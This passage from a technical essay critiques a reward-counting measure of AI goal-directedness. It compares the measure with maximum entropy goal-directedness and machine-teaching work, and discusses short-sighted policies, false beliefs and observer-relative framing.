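The premise about random policies is correct because their average score is 1, so at most one in 256 can score 256 or more. In the shared-terminals environment, exactly one in 256 does.

The inference from "not random" to "goal-directed" is weak because a system can be neither random nor goal-directed. Suppose each starting state in that environment has four numbered doors, and doors with the same number lead to the same terminal state. A machine that always opens door 1 reaches the same terminal state from every start and scores 256, although it may have no information about where the doors lead.

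The formula p = G/(G + 1) gives a probability of 99.6 per cent that this policy came from URS, but this is correct only if URS and UPS are the only possible sources and are equally likely. Suppose instead that, out of 100 systems, one has a randomly drawn goal, ten always use the same door number, and 89 choose at random. If one of these systems goes to A from all five starts, the probability is 9 per cent that it has a goal, 88 per cent that it follows a door habit, and 3 per cent that it chose at random.

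One reply is to add more alternatives to the baseline, as Orseau and colleagues do with their sum over devices. Another is to change the environment. Xu and Rivera mention a causal account of agency, on which an AI system is an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different consequences. We could shuffle the doors separately at each start and let both systems observe the change. The system that pursues A would pick new doors and still score 256. The machine that always opens door 1 would end up in various terminal states, and its average score over all shuffles would be 1. This test distinguishes the two systems, but it requires access to the system itself, while G requires only the policy for one environment.

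### The same volume as a measure of ambiguity

A high score is also weak evidence about which goal a policy serves. Researchers in machine teaching, who study how to choose the most instructive examples for a learner, treat the size of the set of reward functions that make a policy optimal as a measure of ignorance about the goal.

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) consider a teacher who demonstrates a task to a learner that has to infer the reward. They define a policy's behavioural equivalence class as the set of reward functions under which it is optimal, the cone that Ng and Russell described. Each demonstrated action rules out some reward functions. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which Brown and Niekum analyse, draws random sets of reward weights, each weight between −1 and 1, and computes the fraction of sets that fit the demonstrations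 so far. It then adds whichever demonstration reduces this fraction most.

If the demonstrations cover every state and each state has its own reward weight, this fraction is the share of reward functions that make the policy optimal when state rewards are drawn uniformly. Cakmak and Lopes want it to be small because a large value means that the learner still can't tell what the teacher wants, whereas in G a large value counts as evidence of a goal. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) still uses behavioural equivalence classes to judge how well a demonstration conveys a robot's reward function to a person.

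We can state the trade-off exactly when ties have probability zero. Seeing the whole policy gives an observer −log₂(share) bits of information about the reward function. Together with log₂ G, this always adds up to |S| × log₂|A|, so each extra bit of score means one bit less about the goal:

| Policy | log₂ G | Bits learned about the reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, goes left | −0.585 | 2.585 | 2 |
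| Fork, goes right | 0.415 | 1.585 | 2 |
| Shared terminals, always the same one | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The missing information matters when circumstances change. Suppose γ is close to 1 and a system in the fork goes right and then to T1. Its second choice is equally likely to be T0 or T2, so an observer can't predict where it would go if T1 closed. A policy that goes left and would choose T1 at the junction has a lower score, but an observer can infer the system's full ranking from it and predict that the system would go to T1 if T0 closed.

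The defender answers that a policy can have a goal without revealing which one, just as we can tell that a stranger is hurrying somewhere without knowing the destination. The ambiguity may also be harmless in the environment where we observed the policy. Brown and Niekum require the learner to find only a reward function that leads to similar performance, not the teacher's true one. But the worry about advanced AI largely concerns unfamiliar situations, where reward functions that used to make the same actions optimal may no longer do so.

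A small volume is hard to interpret too. Brown and Niekum point out that if a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the fitting reward functions lie on a flat surface with zero volume. Cakmak and Lopes's method then stops as if no uncertainty remained, even though many reward functions still fit. With state rewards, Stay in the two-state environment has zero volume for a similar reason. A small volume can therefore mean that a policy serves a very specific goal, as in the corridor, or that the policy is optimal only when other actions are equally good.

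### Short-sighted policies

Xu and Rivera anticipate the objection that a policy might maximise reward only over the next step or so, and therefore pose little danger. They give what they call a loose argument that such policies score low. Suppose a policy is short-sighted in state s and takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If it is optimal, that reward must be very high, so many other policies that take the same action in s are also optimal there, and the policy's share is low.

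This argument doesn't work, because a far-sighted policy shares its action in s with just as many other policies. With ten states and four actions, 262,144 policies take any given action in s, whatever the reason for taking it. The rewards in the other states determine which of these policies is optimal overall, and under a continuous prior the policies almost never tie.

The case of γ = 0 is a direct counterexample to the claim that a high score means a policy pursues a goal. Every optimal policy is then short-sighted by construction. With independent transition rewards in a deterministic environment, every policy scores exactly 1, but with state rewards, short-sighted policies can score well above 1. For example, in the corridor with γ close to 0, the two most common policies each score 7.1.

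A weaker version of the claim holds. Suppose we produce policies with a short-sighted solver but score them at a high discount rate. In a deterministic environment with independent transition rewards, the short-sighted solver picks every action equally often, so its policies have the same distribution as those from UPS and score 1 on average. Far-sighted policies average at least 1, and in the two-state environment with uniform transition rewards and γ close to 1, they average 1.34. Under this prior, short-sighted policies therefore score the same on average as random ones, which is lower than far-sighted policies but not as low as the argument suggests.

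Xu and Rivera also cite their experiments as preliminary evidence that high-scoring policies pursue long-term reward, at least when γ is high enough. But they set γ to 0.9, so the solver was already far-sighted. The finding therefore can't show that a high score would reveal far-sightedness in a system whose discount rate is unknown.

### Opposite aims

URS draws each reward uniformly between −1 and 1, so a reward function R is as likely as its negative. A policy that minimises R is optimal for −R. Systems that minimise randomly drawn rewards would therefore produce the same mixture of policies as systems that maximise them, so no classifier could distinguish the two groups.

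In the two-state environment with a reward of 1 in state 1, Go to 1 maximises the reward and Go to 0 minimises it, but both score 2. Opposite aims don't always receive equal scores. In the fork, if T1 has the highest reward and T0 the lowest, the maximiser goes right and scores 4/3, while the minimiser goes left and scores 2/3. This difference comes from the layout of the fork, since if we reverse the rewards, the maximiser goes left and gets the lower score.

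This symmetry is desirable for some purposes. A student who guesses on a true-or-false test with 20 questions has about a one in a million chance of getting every answer wrong, so a student who gets them all wrong probably knows the answers. Similarly, a system that reliably brings about the worst outcome is unlikely to do so by accident. A measure meant to warn developers about capable systems should be high whether a system serves human interests or works against them.

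*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, defends the same symmetry in its own measure on these grounds. The paper also describes how to remove it by giving the measure a negative sign when a policy does worse than random on the utility function. This works only when the observer has a particular utility function in mind, so it can't be applied to G, which averages over all of them. A lopsided prior would break the symmetry, which is why Swap's score differs between exponential costs and exponential gains. But such a prior would favour certain shapes of reward function rather than separate good aims from bad ones.

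### Sensible actions based on false beliefs

A system can pursue a goal competently and still act badly because it is wrong about its environment. Suppose a system in the shared-terminals environment wants to reach A but has confused the doors to A and B at one of the five starts, so it goes to A from four starts and to B from the fifth. With state rewards, its score is 0. If we scored its choices according to where it expects the doors to lead, it would score 256.

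Arghal and colleagues found evidence of such mistakes in their grid experiment with GPT-OSS-20B. They decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations and worked out which moves would have been optimal if that map were correct. The table shows the results for grids with increasing numbers of obstacles, from fairly open to a maze with no circular paths:

| Obstacle density | Moves optimal in the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Errors that were optimal on the decoded map |
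|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 58 per cent of the model's errors were optimal on its decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate internal maps, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial fraction of its failures.

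The evidence is limited because, at most densities, the true grid accounts for more of the model's moves than the decoded map does. Arghal and colleagues suggest this happens because they reduced a blurred map to a single position for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid, but allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as optimal. A wrong move can also fit an inaccurate map by chance, especially in an open grid, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Altering the activations in a single layer did not change the model's moves, so the researchers have not established that the decoded map causes them.

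The score also becomes uninformative if we may attribute any false beliefs we like to a system. We could then explain every policy in the shared-terminals environment as an attempt to reach A by a system that is confused about the doors, so every policy would score 256. An observer therefore needs evidence about the system's beliefs from a source other than the actions being scored, such as its decoded activations.

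### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), relies on prediction and doesn't count reward functions. For a utility function U, it works as follows:

1. Take each level of expected utility that some policy can achieve.
2. For each level, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible. This is the predicted behaviour of an agent that pursues U with that degree of competence.
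3. Choose the prediction π* that best fits the actual policy π, and compare it with a uniform guess.

In an MDP with |A| actions per state, the formula is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π Σ [log π*(a | s) + log|A|],

where the sum runs over the decisions that π makes. If U is unknown, the measure is the highest value over a chosen class of utility functions.

For example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and one that always goes away from it both get 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

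The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, which is worth 10 points per step. Cliff squares along the top row cost 10 points and all other squares cost 1. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. In one experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured an optimal policy each time:

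| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to, and MEG for the true reward mostly falls. The last column stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's behavior well. With a single goal square, the search for a utility function found a worse fit than the true reward. This can happen because the search trains a neural network and can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound.

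MEG doesn't reliably identify the goal either. When the researchers replaced a tenth of a policy's actions with random ones, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. The utility function that best predicted the policy was therefore not the one the policy was built to maximise.

MEG and G are easiest to compare using a table with a row for every policy, a column for every reward function, and a mark wherever the policy is optimal for that reward function. G depends mainly on how many marks are in a policy's row. MEG depends on whether the row has a mark in a column with few others, because success at something most policies can do is weak evidence of a goal. Kosoy's measure also scores a policy by its best single goal.

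G and MEG disagree most about specific goals. In the corridor at γ = 0.5, always stepping right scores 0.02 on G because few reward functions make it optimal. Given enough time to reach the end, a utility function that rewards only the last state predicts all nine steps, so MEG gives the policy one bit for each step. The measures also differ on noisy policies. URS with exact optimisation almost never returns a policy that acts randomly a tenth of the time, so the basic version of G does not count such a policy as goal-directed, but its MEG can still be high.

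G has an advantage over MEG when actions themselves can be rewarded. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that every deterministic policy then gets the maximum MEG if the class of utility functions is flexible enough, which is the problem that G was meant to solve. G still distinguishes Stay from Swap. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids the problem by measuring MEG only with respect to other variables, such as states. With a fixed utility function over states, Swap has a MEG of essentially zero over a long run, which agrees with its G score under state rewards.

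That solution makes MEG depend on which variables the observer chooses. If a system pursues something the observer didn't think to include, MEG can be misleadingly low. The paper therefore treats a low value as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

### Measurement relative to an observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a measurement describes only how well a system fits an observer's model of it. They criticise both MEG and Xu and Rivera's language-model classifiers.

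Some of their objections concern unusual cases. If a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it turns, random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour, and they think it is unclear whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole. Both measures give reasonable values here. MEG is zero when actions can't affect the utility, and G is 1 for every policy, which means there is no evidence either way.

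Their point about how finely we specify goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want it now or at any time. For any description of a goal, we can add a condition that the observed behaviour also satisfies, and we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether that condition is part of the goal.

G avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require specifying a goal. If rewarding cheese and rewarding cheese before noon make the same policy optimal, both reward functions count towards that policy's share. But the level of detail in the list of states is still a choice, and it can affect the score. In the fork example, dividing the garage into parking bays raised the average score for going left.

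Rajcic and Søgaard also object to models with only one decision-maker. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and that depends on what the other expects from it. Models that include this reasoning quickly come to require too much computation to solve. An MDP has to treat the second mouse as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities for its moves, and those probabilities may be wrong if the mouse adapts.

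Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, which consists of four choices:

- where the boundary lies between the system and its surroundings;
- which variables determine whether the system causes its own actions;
- what makes a goal meaningful;
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

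Abel and colleagues note that without a standard for meaningful goals, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°. For G, the reward prior and the random baseline supply this standard, and the lists of states and actions fix the boundary between agent and environment. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work.

A defender of G can accept all of this. Xu and Rivera already follow Dennett's view that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system has a goal, and that the question is how useful it is to describe the system as having one. Everyone who uses the same environment, discount rate, reward prior and baseline gets the same score. Speed is also relative to a reference frame, and physicists still measure it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about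 their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings.

The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such a rule for G. If a developer promised to stop training when a model's score reached a certain level, using a different list of states could move the score across that level. The developer would have to choose the list before the first measurement and keep it.

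One way to choose between frames is by how well they predict behaviour, which Abel and colleagues suggest developing into a formal principle. Suppose an observer of the shared-terminals environment has seen a system go to A from four of the five starts. If the system maximises a state reward, it will also go to A from the fifth. If it chooses at random, it will go there a quarter of the time. The observer can test the fifth start, and a frame is bad if its high-scoring policies repeatedly fail such tests. A machine that always opens door 1 would also pass this test, so the observer would have to shuffle the doors too.
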